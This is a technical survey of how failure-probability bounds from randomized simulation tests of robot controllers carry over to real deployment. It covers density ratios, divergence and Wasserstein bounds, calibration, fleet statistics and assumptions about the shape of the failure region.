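Heinlein and colleagues compared five measures in an example with 25 normal distributions and a target violation probability of 1%. For each measure, they calculated the highest risk a designer can allow under P while still guaranteeing the target. This risk is 0.49% with the largest ratio (c ≈ 2), 0.03% with chi-squared, and zero with Kullback–Leibler, total variation and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two densities. For a frozen controller at 95% confidence, showing that the risk is within these limits takes about 600 clean runs with the largest ratio and about 10,000 with chi-squared, but no finite number of runs can show that it is exactly zero.

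The smaller allowances come from the requirement itself, not from loose algebra. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Hu and Hong showed in 2013 that requiring a target under every distribution within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of P is equivalent to requiring a smaller risk under P alone. Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, prove this for a broad class of divergences and give exact formulas for the smaller risk. In the example of Heinlein and colleagues, their Kullback–Leibler formula gives an allowed risk of about 10⁻¹¹, which rounds to zero but would still take 300 billion clean runs to demonstrate. For total variation (TV), the allowed risk is the target minus TV, so it is exactly zero once TV reaches the 1% target.

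A divergence that averages over conditions can stay small even when a small part of Q falls on conditions that are extremely rare under P. With a total variation of 1%, Q can put 1% of its probability on conditions that P never produces. The chi-squared allowance of 0.03% means that some distribution with the same divergence raises an event's probability from 0.03% to 1%, a ratio of 33. A bound of 2 on the density ratio rules out both cases.

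This matters more as the target η gets smaller. Dividing η by ten divides the allowed ε by ten under the ratio bound and by a hundred under the formula √((1 + χ²)ε). Under the Kullback–Leibler formula, it multiplies ln(1/ε) by ten. The average measures are therefore most useful for targets of several percent, or when the ratio has no useful maximum.

Estimating the distribution from a log leads to the same difficulty. For data sorted into classes, Jiang and Guan set the allowed Kullback–Leibler divergence using a standard large-sample approximation. This divergence grows with the number of classes and is inversely proportional to the number of observations. Suppose the robot's engineers sort 2,000 logged trips into 100 classes and simulate conditions with the logged frequencies. At 95% confidence, the true frequencies are within a divergence of about 0.031 of the logged ones. To meet a target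 of 1% in real operation, the risk in simulation can be at most 0.017%. For a target of 0.1%, it can be at most about 10⁻¹⁷.

Lam and Li reduce this loss by assuming a family of distributions, such as bell curves, so that the allowed divergence depends on the number of unknown parameters instead of the number of classes. With two unknown parameters and the same 2,000 trips, the divergence is about 0.0015, and a target of 0.1% allows a risk of 0.009%. The result then depends on real conditions following a distribution in that family.

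### Distances that measure how far conditions move

The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn P into Q. A small Wasserstein distance does not by itself limit Q(V). The distance can still seem a natural choice for robots, because a floor with friction 0.651 is almost the same as one with 0.650. It also stays finite when Q reaches slightly outside the sampled range.

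Suppose V consists of 1,000 slivers spread evenly over the friction range from 0.2 to 1.2, each 10⁻⁸ wide. Then P(V) is 10⁻⁵, but every friction value is within about 0.0005 of a sliver. Moving each value to the nearest sliver takes an average shift of 0.00025 and makes the robot fail on every run. If V is instead a single interval of the same total width in the middle of the range, the same average shift can raise Q(V) only to about 3.2%. Controllers with these two failure sets have the same violation probability in simulation, so a bound has to use how V is arranged as well as ε.

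Lam and Li explain the difference using the known result that, for a fixed V, the highest Q(V) within a given Wasserstein distance equals the probability under P of V enlarged to include all conditions within some distance of it. A divergence bound instead leaves V unchanged and adjusts the allowed risk. With a Wasserstein bound, lowering the risk in the original problem would not be enough, so Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, build the form of the safety constraint into the optimization problem.

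The Prohorov distance has the same limitation. If it is at most ρ, then Q(V) is at most ρ plus the probability under P of being within ρ of V. A count of failures estimates P(V), but not how many successful runs were within ρ of a failure. To use either distance, the engineer must know how quickly safety can change with conditions, or test for failures in a margin around each sampled condition.

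## Deployment on a single machine with fixed parameters

Many controllers run on one particular robot, whose mass, friction and sensor delay have fixed values x* that the engineers don't know. Q then puts all its probability on x*, while a continuous P gives that point zero probability, so c is infinite. The bounds for an infinite c don't help either, because the truncated bound counts x* as a failure and the total variation distance between P and Q is 1.

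Chance still affects each run, so let the violation rate v(x) be the share of runs in which a machine with parameters x breaks the requirement. The simulated test limits the average of v over P to ε, but the robot's owner needs to know v(x*), which could be anything from 0 to 1. In the example with five randomized parameters, a bound of ε = 10⁻⁵ would still hold if robots failed on every run within a region a tenth as wide as the sampled range in each parameter, since 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵.

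For ε to mean anything here, P has to describe either the population the robot came from or what the engineers know about it.

### A fleet drawn from P

Suppose a manufacturer builds many robots whose parameters follow the distribution P. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average in at most 1/k of cases, so at most 1/k of the robots have a violation rate above kε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, at most 1% of robots fail more than once in a thousand runs, and at most one robot in 100,000 fails every time.

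In a fleet of 500, the expected number of robots that exceed the target failure rate of 0.1% is therefore at most five. The probability that the fleet contains a robot that always fails is at most 0.5%. Both bounds hold even if the robots aren't independent, for instance because they share a batch of motors. But in that case, most fleets may have no bad robots while a few have many.

If the factory's distribution differs from P, these shares must be multiplied by c. Broad uniform ranges rarely match production, and c can then be very large, as it was for Gräfe and colleagues' quadcopter.

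The factor k appears because the test runs each simulated robot once, which measures only the average failure rate. Schnitzer and colleagues' bound needs no such factor because it directly limits the share of environments with poor performance.

### P as a belief about one robot

P can also represent the engineers' uncertainty about one robot. *SPiDR* treats the sampling distribution this way, as a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any data from the machine. P(V) is then the engineers' probability that the robot's next run fails. By Markov's inequality, they can be at least 99% sure that its violation rate is at most 0.1%.

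Under this reading, if the parameters alone decide the outcome, the robot fails either always or never, and the probability that it ever fails is at most 10⁻⁵ however many times it runs. If chance also affects the outcome, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 runs can be as high as 1%. The chance that the test samples were misleading, β, is 5%, which is much larger than 10⁻⁵. Believing the 10⁻⁵ bound that strongly therefore also requires a much smaller β, which raises ε somewhat.

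P also has to match the engineers' beliefs about the machine's parameters. If P makes friction uniform between 0.2 and 1.2, they must be certain that friction isn't 0.15 and consider 0.25 as likely as 0.65. A colleague with different beliefs can use the same test, but has to multiply ε by the largest ratio of their own density to P's.

### How calibration raises the ratio

Calibration means measuring the real machine and updating the belief. Let L(x) be the likelihood, which is the probability (or density) of the observed measurements if the parameters are x. Bayes' rule multiplies the original density by L(x) and rescales the result so that it integrates to 1. The ratio of updated to original belief is therefore

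r(x) = L(x) / ∫ L(y) p(y) dy,

the likelihood divided by its average over P. Its largest value is c. A precise measurement makes the likelihood high for a few parameter values and almost zero elsewhere, so its maximum is far above its average.

If the engineers measure friction with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.02, and the reading is well inside the sampled range of 0.2 to 1.2, then c is about 20. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the standard deviation to 0.002 and raises c to about 200. The table shows the effect of measuring all five parameters with independent errors, again with readings well inside the sampled ranges.

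| Measurement error, as a share of the sampled range | c for one parameter | c for five parameters | cε after 300,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1,010 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 8 | 32,300 | 32% |
| 2% | 20 | 3.2 million | none |

So the more the engineers know about the robot, the weaker the transferred bound becomes, even though measuring a robot doesn't make it more dangerous. The updated failure probability, averaged over all the readings they might get, equals the original probability, which is at most ε. A few readings point towards the failure region and raise the probability a lot, while most lower it. A count of clean runs doesn't show where the failure region is, so the bound cε has to allow for the worst reading.

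The old samples are also a poor test of this robot, because few of them resemble it. About N/c of the N runs count as draws from the updated belief, and with c = 3.2 million that is less than one run out of 300,000. Drawing new samples from the updated belief solves this by making the ratio c equal to 1. About 3,000 runs without a failure then establish a failure probability of at most 0.1%, however precise the measurements were. This bound depends on the assumed measurement error, and if the true error is larger, the new samples may leave out the real robot.

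Researchers usually judge calibration by performance, but performance can improve while c rises. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) compares amounts of real measurement and widths of randomization by the return, the total reward the controller collects. It also cites earlier work in which 20 to 50 real episodes substantially improved a pendulum controller trained with randomization.

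### A finite list of candidate simulators

The ratio is finite if the real machine matches one of M candidate simulators. Uniform sampling gives each candidate probability 1/M, and Q gives the matching one probability 1, so c = M and the machine's violation rate is at most Mε. With 100 candidates and 300,000 runs without a violation, the bound is 0.1%.

If the choice of simulator alone decides the outcome, each candidate either always fails or never does, so P(V) is a multiple of 1/M. If ε is below 1/M, no candidate fails. No such threshold exists for a continuous P, because a failure region can have arbitrarily small probability.

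A finite list still has the problem of many parameters. Ten values for each of five parameters make 100,000 candidates, and Mε is then practically 100%. The real robot's friction will also usually lie between two listed values.

### Controllers that identify the machine

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studies this finite case but bounds lost reward instead of failures. In the paper's model, the computer picks one of M simulators at random at the start of each episode and keeps it for all H steps. The real machine behaves exactly like one of these simulators. All the simulators have the same finite sets of states and actions, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Training finds the controller with the highest average reward over the M simulators. The sim-to-real gap is how much less reward this controller earns on the real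 machine than the best controller for that machine would, and it can't exceed H.

The controller may use its memory of the episode so far to identify the machine it is running on. Suppose a robot's position error doubles at every step, and each command is added to the error on one machine but subtracted on another, whose motor is wired in reverse. If the command is always k times the current error, the error is multiplied by 2 + k on one machine and by 2 − k on the other. These two factors average 2, so on at least one machine the error at least doubles at every step. A controller with memory can send a small command, see whether it was added or subtracted, and then cancel the error. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes collections of systems that no fixed linear rule based on the current state can stabilize, although a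 rule that also uses a few past observations can.

Chen and colleagues consider two cases. In the separated case, any two simulators differ by at least δ in their predictions for some state and action. The gap is then at most of order

D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴,

where S is the number of states and D is the longest expected time needed to get from any state to any other. This grows only very slowly with the length of the episode. Without separation, some simulators may be too similar to tell apart, and the gap is at most of order

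D √(M³ H log(MH)).

The loss per step still shrinks as the episode gets longer. A lower bound also shows that any controller can face a gap of order √(DMH) for some set of simulators, so growth with √H is unavoidable in general.

One factor of M in each formula comes from averaging over the simulators. The proof first constructs a simple controller that loses at most C on every simulator. The trained controller has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most C. No loss is negative, so the M losses add up to at most MC, and all of that loss could fall on the real machine. This is the rule Q(V) ≤ cP(V) with c = M and lost reward in place of violations.

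The other factors of M come from the simple controller. In the separated case, it compares two candidates at a time by going to a state where their predictions differ, trying the relevant action repeatedly and discarding the candidate that fits worse. It makes M − 1 comparisons, and may have to try up to M routes to reach each test state because it doesn't yet know which simulator is real. Its loss therefore grows with M², and averaging raises this to M³. Without separation, the controller follows the most favourable remaining candidate until that candidate's predictions are too far off. The loss then grows with √M, which averaging raises to √(M³).

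For an infinite family of simulators, Chen and colleagues divide C by the probability of sampling a simulator close to the real one, then add an allowance for differences among the close simulators. If "close" means that each of five sampled parameters falls within a window a tenth as wide as its range, C is multiplied by 100,000. They also assume that the trained controller's reward changes smoothly near the real machine's parameters. A narrow failure region around x* would make the allowance large.

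These formulas omit constant factors, so they don't give a numerical guarantee for a particular robot. Even if the constant is 1, with M = 10 and D = 10 the formula for the case without separation falls below H only after about 1.7 million steps, or about nine hours at 50 steps a second. The formulas also require a finite set of actions, while motor commands are usually continuous. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), on balancing a pole on a cart, reports finding no bound on the gap under domain randomization that avoids this restriction.

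The most serious limitation for safety is that D must be finite, so the machine has to be able to recover from every state. Chen and colleagues give an example where it can't. The controller first chooses among M actions, and only one leads to a state that earns rewards. The right action is different in each simulator, and the controller can't find out which it is beforehand or go back after choosing. It chooses wrongly with probability 1 − 1/M and then misses almost all the reward. A robot that can break itself in a fall also has a state it can't leave, so the theorems don't cover it.

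### Fitting the distribution to real data

Fickinger and colleagues study a form of calibration they call offline domain randomization. Engineers record transitions from the real machine, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. They then choose the normal distribution over simulator parameters that makes these transitions most likely, and train the controller on simulators drawn from it.

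The main theorem states that, as the number of transitions grows, the fitted curve shrinks to a single point at the true parameters. It requires several assumptions:

- The real machine belongs to the simulated family, and its recorded transitions are independent.
- The transition probabilities are bounded and vary continuously with the parameters, which have known limits.
- Every fitted curve under consideration gives each recorded transition at least some fixed positive probability.
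- Only the curve concentrated on the true parameters reproduces the machine's behaviour exactly.

The result also means that c, measured against a continuous P, grows without limit as data accumulate. More data has the opposite effect on lost reward, because training now uses the fitted distribution. Once that distribution gives the real simulator a probability of at least α, the averaging step multiplies C by 1/α instead of M. The gap then grows with M² instead of M³ in the separated case, and with √M instead of √(M³) otherwise. In the example with M = 10 and D = 10, if α is close to 1, the formula falls below H after about 11,700 steps, or four minutes.

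Fickinger and colleagues tested the fitting method on a simulated robot arm with four unknown masses. Fitting can make the curve too narrow while its centre is still wrong, so they also tried a version that rewards wider curves. This reduced the error in the estimated masses from 6.19 to 1.44 kg with 20 recorded trajectories, and from 3.35 to 2.28 kg with 40. The new version's error was larger with twice the data, which is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees only eventual convergence.

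The same experiment shows how much calibration can raise c. The search range for each mass was about 20% either side of its true value. With 40 trajectories, the fitted standard deviations were between 4% and 6% of the true masses. If P is uniform over the search ranges, and the fitted curve treats the masses as independent and stops at the edges of those ranges, c is about 126. A test of 300,000 runs over the search ranges without a failure would then bound the failure probability under the fitted curve at 0.13%.

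That bound still wouldn't apply to the arm. The curve is chosen because it fits the data best, and its width doesn't measure how uncertain the true masses are. The theorems also don't establish how many transitions are enough, and none limits the probability of a violation.

If the records don't determine all the parameters, the method converges only to the set of curves that fit the records equally well. For example, if a robot has never braked hard, its records may fit several friction values, and the controller might be safe at only some of them.

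If the real machine is outside the simulated family, Fickinger and colleagues add a penalty to the gap. Their theorem states the penalty as 4H²Δ, but their proof gives 2H²Δ. H is the number of steps in an episode, and Δ is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real and fitted probabilities of the next state. For an episode of 100 steps, even the smaller penalty reaches 100, the largest possible loss, when Δ is 0.5%.

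### Successful transfer and failure bounds

*SPiDR* addresses safety on a single machine more directly. It proves that the expected cost on the real machine is at most the average simulated cost plus a penalty, which grows with the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. Nobody knows this distance in advance, so the algorithm uses the disagreement among randomly drawn simulators about the next state, multiplied by a weight that the engineer chooses. This substitute works best when the real machine is close to the simulated ones. The resulting controllers stayed within their cost limits on two real robotic platforms. The guarantee limits only the expected cost, so occasional high-cost failures are still possible.

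Such experiments show that transfer can work, but the number of machines tested limits what can be inferred about others. Even if the ten real drones of Eschmann and colleagues were drawn at random from the population of interest and all flew without a violation, up to 26% of that population could still fail every time, at 95% confidence. With two machines, the figure would be 78%. The ten drones differed so much in weight that the researchers probably chose them for variety rather than at random.

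More flights with the same drones don't lower these figures. If each of the ten drones completed 100 independent flights without a violation, the average failure rate of those ten would be at most about 0.3%, but an eleventh drone could still be of a kind that always fails. For someone who owns a single drone, tests of other drones may not apply. But 100 flights of that drone under its normal conditions without a violation would bound its failure rate at about 3%, whatever P was.

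## Using the shape of the failure region to get a tighter bound

The bound includes the factor c because a controller might fail only where the density ratio is highest. Engineers often have reason to think that theirs does not, because a robot that can carry 10 kg across ice can usually carry 5 kg across a dry floor. Assuming this kind of pattern restricts the shape of V, and some restrictions remove c from the bound.

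### Shrinking the sampled range towards a nominal condition

A condition is safe if it lies outside V. Suppose the set of safe conditions is star-shaped about a nominal condition x₀, such as a typical floor with a typical load. This means that if the robot is safe at some condition, it is also safe at every condition on the straight line from there to x₀.

Draw X from P and move it towards x₀ by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

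Y = x₀ + λ(X − x₀).

If P is uniform on a box or ball that contains x₀, then Y is uniform on a smaller copy, shrunk towards x₀. Let Q be the distribution of Y. Since Y lies on the line from x₀ to X, Y is safe whenever X is safe. So Y can be in V only if X is too, and

Q(V) = Pr(Y ∈ V) ≤ Pr(X ∈ V) = P(V) ≤ ε.

The proof doesn't use the uniform density, so it works for any P. If chance also affects the outcome, the proof still works if the violation rate never falls along any line leading away from x₀.

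This argument can be applied to the mobile robot, whose five windows each cover one-fifth of the sampled range. If x₀ is the point with friction 0.7, payload 5 kg, delay 10 ms, motor strength 1 and slope 0, shrinking the sampled box towards x₀ by a factor of five gives exactly these windows. The rule with c = 3,125 gave a bound of 3.1%, but if the safe set is star-shaped about x₀, the bound is 0.001%.

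The argument requires the same λ for every parameter. Suppose the robot fails only when payload is far from nominal and friction is very close to nominal, so the failure region is a thin wedge that widens away from x₀. The safe set is still star-shaped. But if friction narrows to a fifth of its range while payload keeps its full range, the whole wedge stays inside the window and Q(V) = 5P(V), where 5 is the full factor c.

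A stronger requirement on the safe set allows a different factor for each parameter. For every safe condition, the whole box with that condition and x₀ at opposite corners must also be safe. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, call such a set unirectangular. The wedge does not meet this requirement. For sets that do, the proof above works with a separate λ for each parameter.

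### Uniform sampling as the worst case

Barmish and Lagoa's *The Uniform Distribution* (1997) shows how shape can determine which distribution to sample when engineers know only the range of each parameter. It considers every distribution in which the parameters are independent and each density is symmetric about its nominal value and never increases with distance from it. This class includes centred bell curves cut off at the ends of the range, and uniform distributions on narrower centred windows. The theorems concern the stability of control systems, where a calculated quantity must stay inside a convex target set that is symmetric about the quantity's nominal value. Uniform sampling over the full ranges then gives the lowest probability of staying inside, so a failure bound from uniform tests holds for the whole class without being multiplied by a correction factor.

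Any density in the class is a mixture of uniform densities on centred intervals, so we only need to compare uniform distributions on boxes. Narrowing one parameter's range keeps the slices of the safe set nearest the nominal value. In a convex, symmetric set those slices are the largest, so the fraction of the box that is safe can't decrease.

Lagoa and Barmish report the same result for unirectangular safe sets. It also holds for star-shaped safe sets if the sampled range is a ball and the density depends only on the distance from x₀. If the safe set is convex but not symmetric, the bound at most doubles. This follows from counting a condition as a failure if either it or its mirror image through x₀ fails. The remaining safe set is then convex and symmetric, and the enlarged failure region has probability at most 2P(V), so Q(V) ≤ 2ε for the whole class.

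In one example, a least-squares problem has 15 uncertain numbers. Violations can be ruled out entirely only if every error is below 0.0112. With a limit of 0.018, about 60% larger, the probability of a violation is still at most about 0.0001 for any distribution in the class.

They also describe a circuit for which uniform sampling is too optimistic. It has two uncertain capacitors, and its output must stay within 96.3 volts. When both capacitances are uniform over their full ranges, the circuit violates the limit with probability 31%. When they are uniform over certain narrower ranges around their nominal values, that probability rises to 51%. The worst distribution in the class is still uniform on some smaller box, possibly with some parameters fixed at their nominal values. But finding that box requires a search over all the widths, which is impractical with many parameters.

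Without independence, a convex safe set may not tighten the bound. In the earlier example where heavy loads weaken the motors, real conditions lie in a thin strip and c is about 10. If the robot fails only in the corner with the heaviest loads and weakest motors, the safe set can be convex, but the factor stays at 10 because the whole failing corner lies in the strip.

### Sampling from a wider distribution

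Convexity can give a much stronger result than Q(V) ≤ ε. Suppose the simulator also draws downhill slopes, down to −0.15, so that the robot's window lies within the middle fifth of every sampled range. Suppose also that the safe set is convex and the robot fails at some condition v in the window. Then some flat surface through v has no safe conditions on one side. A box centred on v, with 80% of the sampled width in each parameter, fits inside the sampled range. The surface cuts this box in half, and the robot fails throughout one half, so P(V) is at least ½ × 0.8⁵, or about 16%. Seventeen runs without a failure would therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the robot never fails anywhere in the window. Almost all of this assurance comes from assuming convexity, so engineers need very good grounds for that assumption.

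Nemirovski and Shapiro use convexity to certify risks that are too small to test directly. They note that a modified scenario method can replace the usual sample size, proportional to 1/η, with one that hardly depends on the target η. The method samples from a deliberately widened distribution. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, states a version for testing a finished design, which has three requirements:

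- The quantity that the requirement limits is a constant plus a weighted sum of the uncertain deviations, and it must stay in a closed convex set.
- The deviations average zero, and some normal distribution with mean zero "convexly dominates" them. This means that the average of any convex function that grows at most linearly is at least as high under the normal distribution.
- The target η is at most 0.01.

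Let z be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability η. Suppose we draw deviations from the dominating normal distribution and multiply them by 1.8z. By the theorem, if the violation probability under these enlarged deviations is at most 1/4, then Q(V) ≤ η.

For η = 10⁻⁶, z is about 4.75, so multiplying the deviations by nine is enough. Nemirovski's example has 100 normally distributed deviations. If 11 runs with the enlarged deviations are all clean, then at 95% confidence the violation probability under those deviations is at most 1/4, and the original risk is therefore at most one in a million. A direct test would take about three million clean runs. The density ratio would not help here, because c is 9¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵.

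An example with one deviation and a single safety threshold shows why this works. If draws from a bell curve nine times as wide as the original cross the threshold at most a quarter of the time, the threshold is at least six original standard deviations from the mean. Fewer than one in a billion draws from the original curve then cross it.

For the mobile robot, widening the distribution is a problem. A uniform friction window from 0.6 to 0.8 has a dominating normal distribution with standard deviation 0.08. A target of one in a million increases that standard deviation to 0.68, which would make friction negative in about 15% of draws. Even without the negative values, the robot would have to succeed in three-quarters of conditions far more extreme than any it will meet. The affine form also excludes most robot simulations, because the outcome of a run isn't a weighted sum of friction, load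 and delay.

Nemirovski also gives a sufficient sample size for choosing a design with n adjustable numbers, 5n ln n + 4 ln(1/β), which doesn't depend on the target failure probability. For ten adjustable numbers and 95% confidence, that is 128 samples, compared with about 16 million for the ordinary scenario approach at a target of one in a million. But the design must meet the requirement in every enlarged sample, so it may be far more cautious than necessary, or there may be no design that does.

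Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020), in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, point out that Nemirovski and Shapiro's method has no guarantee on how much this caution worsens the solution. The method also requires light tails, where extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. For heavy-tailed risks such as insurance losses, Blanchet and colleagues sample only from a set that contains the dangerous outcomes and whose probability is of the same order as the target. In a problem with 15 variables and a target of one in a thousand, this reduces the number of sampled constraints from over 200,000 to 2,000. As the target shrinks, the objective value of their solution stays within a constant factor of the optimum.

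Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, keep the original samples and scale the design instead. If a capacity x has to exceed a random load, they require x/s to exceed every sampled load, with s greater than 1. This is equivalent to multiplying every load by s. For a target failure probability of one in a thousand at 99% confidence, with one adjustable number and normal tails, s = 1.2 reduces the number of samples required from the standard formula's 11,211 to 1,359.

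The guarantee is weaker because it applies only as the target η approaches zero. For any small δ, the violation probability is at most η^(1−δ) once η is small enough, but the theorem doesn't establish how small that is. Even if the bound holds at η = 0.001, with δ = 0.1 it is about 0.002, twice the target. The method also requires the range of conditions to be unbounded in at least one direction, so it doesn't cover uniform ranges like the robot's. Finally, the constraint must scale in a regular way when the design and the disturbances grow or shrink together, and even the short formula xz − x + z − 1 doesn't do this.

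### A limit on how fast the safety margin changes

Let f(x) be the amount by which a run at condition x exceeds its limit, with f(x) negative if the run is within the limit. Another possible assumption is that f changes by at most L per unit of distance between conditions. This doesn't require a nominal condition or a convex set. If a run at x exceeds the limit by m, every condition closer than m/L to x also fails. This ball of conditions is part of V, so its probability can't exceed ε, which limits m.

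With each sampled range scaled to length 1, P is uniform on a unit cube. The table gives the radius of the largest ball that a test with ε = 10⁻⁵ could miss. The last column gives the number of clean runs needed, at 95% confidence, to reduce the radius in the middle of the cube to 0.05.

| Parameters | Radius, ignoring edges | Radius at a corner | Clean runs for 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 29 |
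| 2 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 380 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 12 trillion |

With ten parameters, a ball-shaped failure region can be more than half as wide as the sampled cube and still go undetected. If the ball is centered at a corner of the cube, only a small part of it lies inside the sampled range, so its radius can be twice as large.

Suppose a violation means that the five-parameter robot tilts by more than 20°, and its peak tilt changes by at most 30° per unit of distance. After 300,000 clean runs, the robot could still tilt by up to 24.3° somewhere in the sampled range, because 30 × 0.143 is 4.3. The engineers can instead count every tilt above 15.7° as a failure during testing. If none occur, the robot stays within 20° everywhere in the sampled range, with 95% confidence. This holds for every Q inside that range, whatever c is.

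Kanamori and Takeda developed this argument for the scenario approach in *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* (2010). They consider conditions in a ball. Another ball centred near its edge lies partly outside it, so they use the smallest probability that a ball of a given size can have when centred on any allowed condition. In an investment example with radius 1 and L = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ allows a violation of up to 0.08 with three uncertain returns, 0.44 with ten and 0.69 with twenty. The designs require between 840,000 and 3.2 million samples.

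For a finished design, the method uses the measured values of f instead of only counting failures. It takes the worst value in new random tests and adds an allowance for what those tests missed. At 99% confidence, an allowance of about 0.2 requires 1,243 tests with three uncertain returns, 114 million with ten and 1.3 × 10¹⁵ with twenty.

*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach and an Extension to a Class* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) gives a more general form. If every ball of radius ρ has probability at least g(ρ), the worst violation is at most L times the radius at which g equals ε. In n dimensions, g(ρ) shrinks in proportion to ρⁿ, so halving the allowed violation takes about 2ⁿ times as many samples.

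The dimension that matters for the bound is the number of ways conditions can vary independently. One of the paper's examples is the design of a detector for cyber-attacks on a power network. The disturbance is a signal made of many cosine waves, but a single random number sets all their strengths, so the problem behaves as if it had one dimension, and g(ρ) is 0.142ρ. Sensor noise drawn independently at each of 100 steps has 100 dimensions, which makes the bound useless. Dropping a parameter that can't affect failure reduces both the dimension and c.

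Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also explain why the bound limits the size of violations instead of ruling them out. Suppose a designer wants the largest x that doesn't exceed any condition between 0 and 1. The best design for the samples is the smallest sampled value. That value is always above 0, but only designs at or below 0 meet the requirement everywhere. In problems like this, a design optimized on samples always violates the requirement somewhere, so it needs a safety buffer.

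### Whether learned controllers fit these assumptions

Both learned controllers and ordinary physics can produce an isolated pocket of failures surrounded by safe conditions. For example, a payload on a springy mount resonates with the robot's steps at a particular mass, so the robot might fall over at 5 kg but stay upright at 3 and 7 kg. The safe set is then neither convex nor star-shaped around a nominal payload of 3 kg.

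A limited rate of change allows pockets but restricts their depth. Contact breaks the assumption that the rate is limited. When a robot's foot just clears a stair, its peak tilt may be 5°, but with slightly less clearance it trips and falls. Peak tilt jumps, so no finite L exists. Switching between control modes can have the same effect. Engineers can sometimes use a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the foot's clearance before first contact, and require a minimum value, but this covers only the part of the run before the jump.

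Even without jumps, L can be too large to be useful. If each control step enlarges the difference between two nearby runs by 5%, the difference grows 131-fold over 100 steps. For a neural network, multiplying together the largest amplification of each layer gives a valid limit on how fast its commands can change. That limit is usually far above the network's real rate of change, and compounding over a whole run increases it further.

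Operating windows at the edge of the sampled range cause a different problem for the shrinking argument. The map that shrinks the sampled range to the window has one fixed point, which must be x₀. For a friction window from 0.6 to 0.7 in a range from 0.2 to 1.2, x₀ is about 0.64. For a window from 0.2 to 0.3, x₀ is 0.2, the slipperiest floor in the simulator, so the safe set would have to be star-shaped about the floor where a fall is most likely. Sampling friction down to 0.1 moves x₀ to 0.21 and lets the test find any failures on floors just slipperier than the window.

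The rate-of-change bound is less sensitive to edges. When the condition is at the edge of one of the five ranges, half of each ball lies outside that range, and the undetected radius rises from 0.072 to 0.082. The radius doubles only when the condition is at the edge of all five.

### Evidence for a shape

More simulated runs can disprove a shape but are a poor way to establish one. In the shrinking argument, without any assumption about V,

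Q(V) ≤ P(V) + Pr(Y fails and X is safe).

The last term measures how badly the star-shaped assumption fails for this window. Estimating it requires runs at Y, which is drawn from Q, so those runs already test the controller under deployment conditions. Engineers who can do them don't need the assumption. Less demanding tests can still reveal a false assumption. For example, engineers can tighten the tilt limit until failures appear, then rerun each failing condition farther from x₀. If any of those runs succeeds, the safe set for the tighter limit isn't star-shaped.

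Physics provides better evidence when the requirement is simple. A wheeled robot moving at speed u, with reaction delay τ and friction μ, stops in a distance of uτ + u²/(2μg) if it always brakes with full grip, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This distance grows as friction falls or delay rises, so if the robot overran its limit anywhere in the example's window, it would also overrun at every lower friction and longer delay. Those conditions make up at least 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the sampled range, and the 300,000 clean runs rule out a failure region that large. But a learned controller may not brake with full grip every time, so the engineers must prove that it does or put the braking in a separate program.

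Lagoa and Barmish replace the assumption with a calculation, which needs an algorithm that can prove a whole box of conditions safe. The engineers draw conditions uniformly and, for each one, try to prove that the box with that condition and x₀ at opposite corners is safe. The conditions that pass form a unirectangular set inside the true safe set, so the share that fails estimates an upper limit on the violation probability for every distribution in the class, whatever the shape of V. In a stability problem with parameter ranges about 40% wider than the classical theory guarantees, 99.936% of 100,000 draws passed. The proof is difficult for a learned robot controller because it has to cover the network, the machine and every contact over a whole run.

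Evidence for a limit on the rate of change has to come from a similar analysis of the equations. Engineers can run the simulator at pairs of nearby conditions and compare the margins, but the steepest change they find is only a lower limit on L, and the bound requires an upper limit.

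## Choosing between new samples, reweighting and trials in deployment

Suppose the mobile robot's real conditions fill a fifth of the sampled range in each of its five parameters, and the target is at most one failure in a thousand. The 300,000 failure-free runs give a deployment bound of 3.1%, about thirty times too high. With c = 3,125, meeting the target by continuing the same test would take 9.4 million runs without a failure. Engineers can usually meet it with less work by changing P, by checking which existing runs resemble real use, or by testing the real robot.

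### One test for several possible sites

If the engineers know Q and trust the simulator, they should sample from Q. Then c = 1, and 2,995 clean runs are enough. If they know only that Q is one of several candidates, for instance because the company hasn't yet decided which building the robot will work in, a single test can cover all of them.

Let the candidates have densities q₁, …, q_M, and let m(x) be the largest of these densities at x. For the ratio to be at most c for every candidate, p(x) must be at least m(x)/c everywhere. Since p integrates to 1, this requires

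c ≥ ∫ m(x) dx.

Sampling in proportion to m achieves this value, so no other P has a lower worst-case ratio. Madhusudanarao and Singh prove the result for finite lists of conditions and candidates, with a sum in place of the integral. The resulting c is 1 if all the candidates are the same and M if no two of them overlap. For two candidates, it is 1 plus the total variation distance between them.

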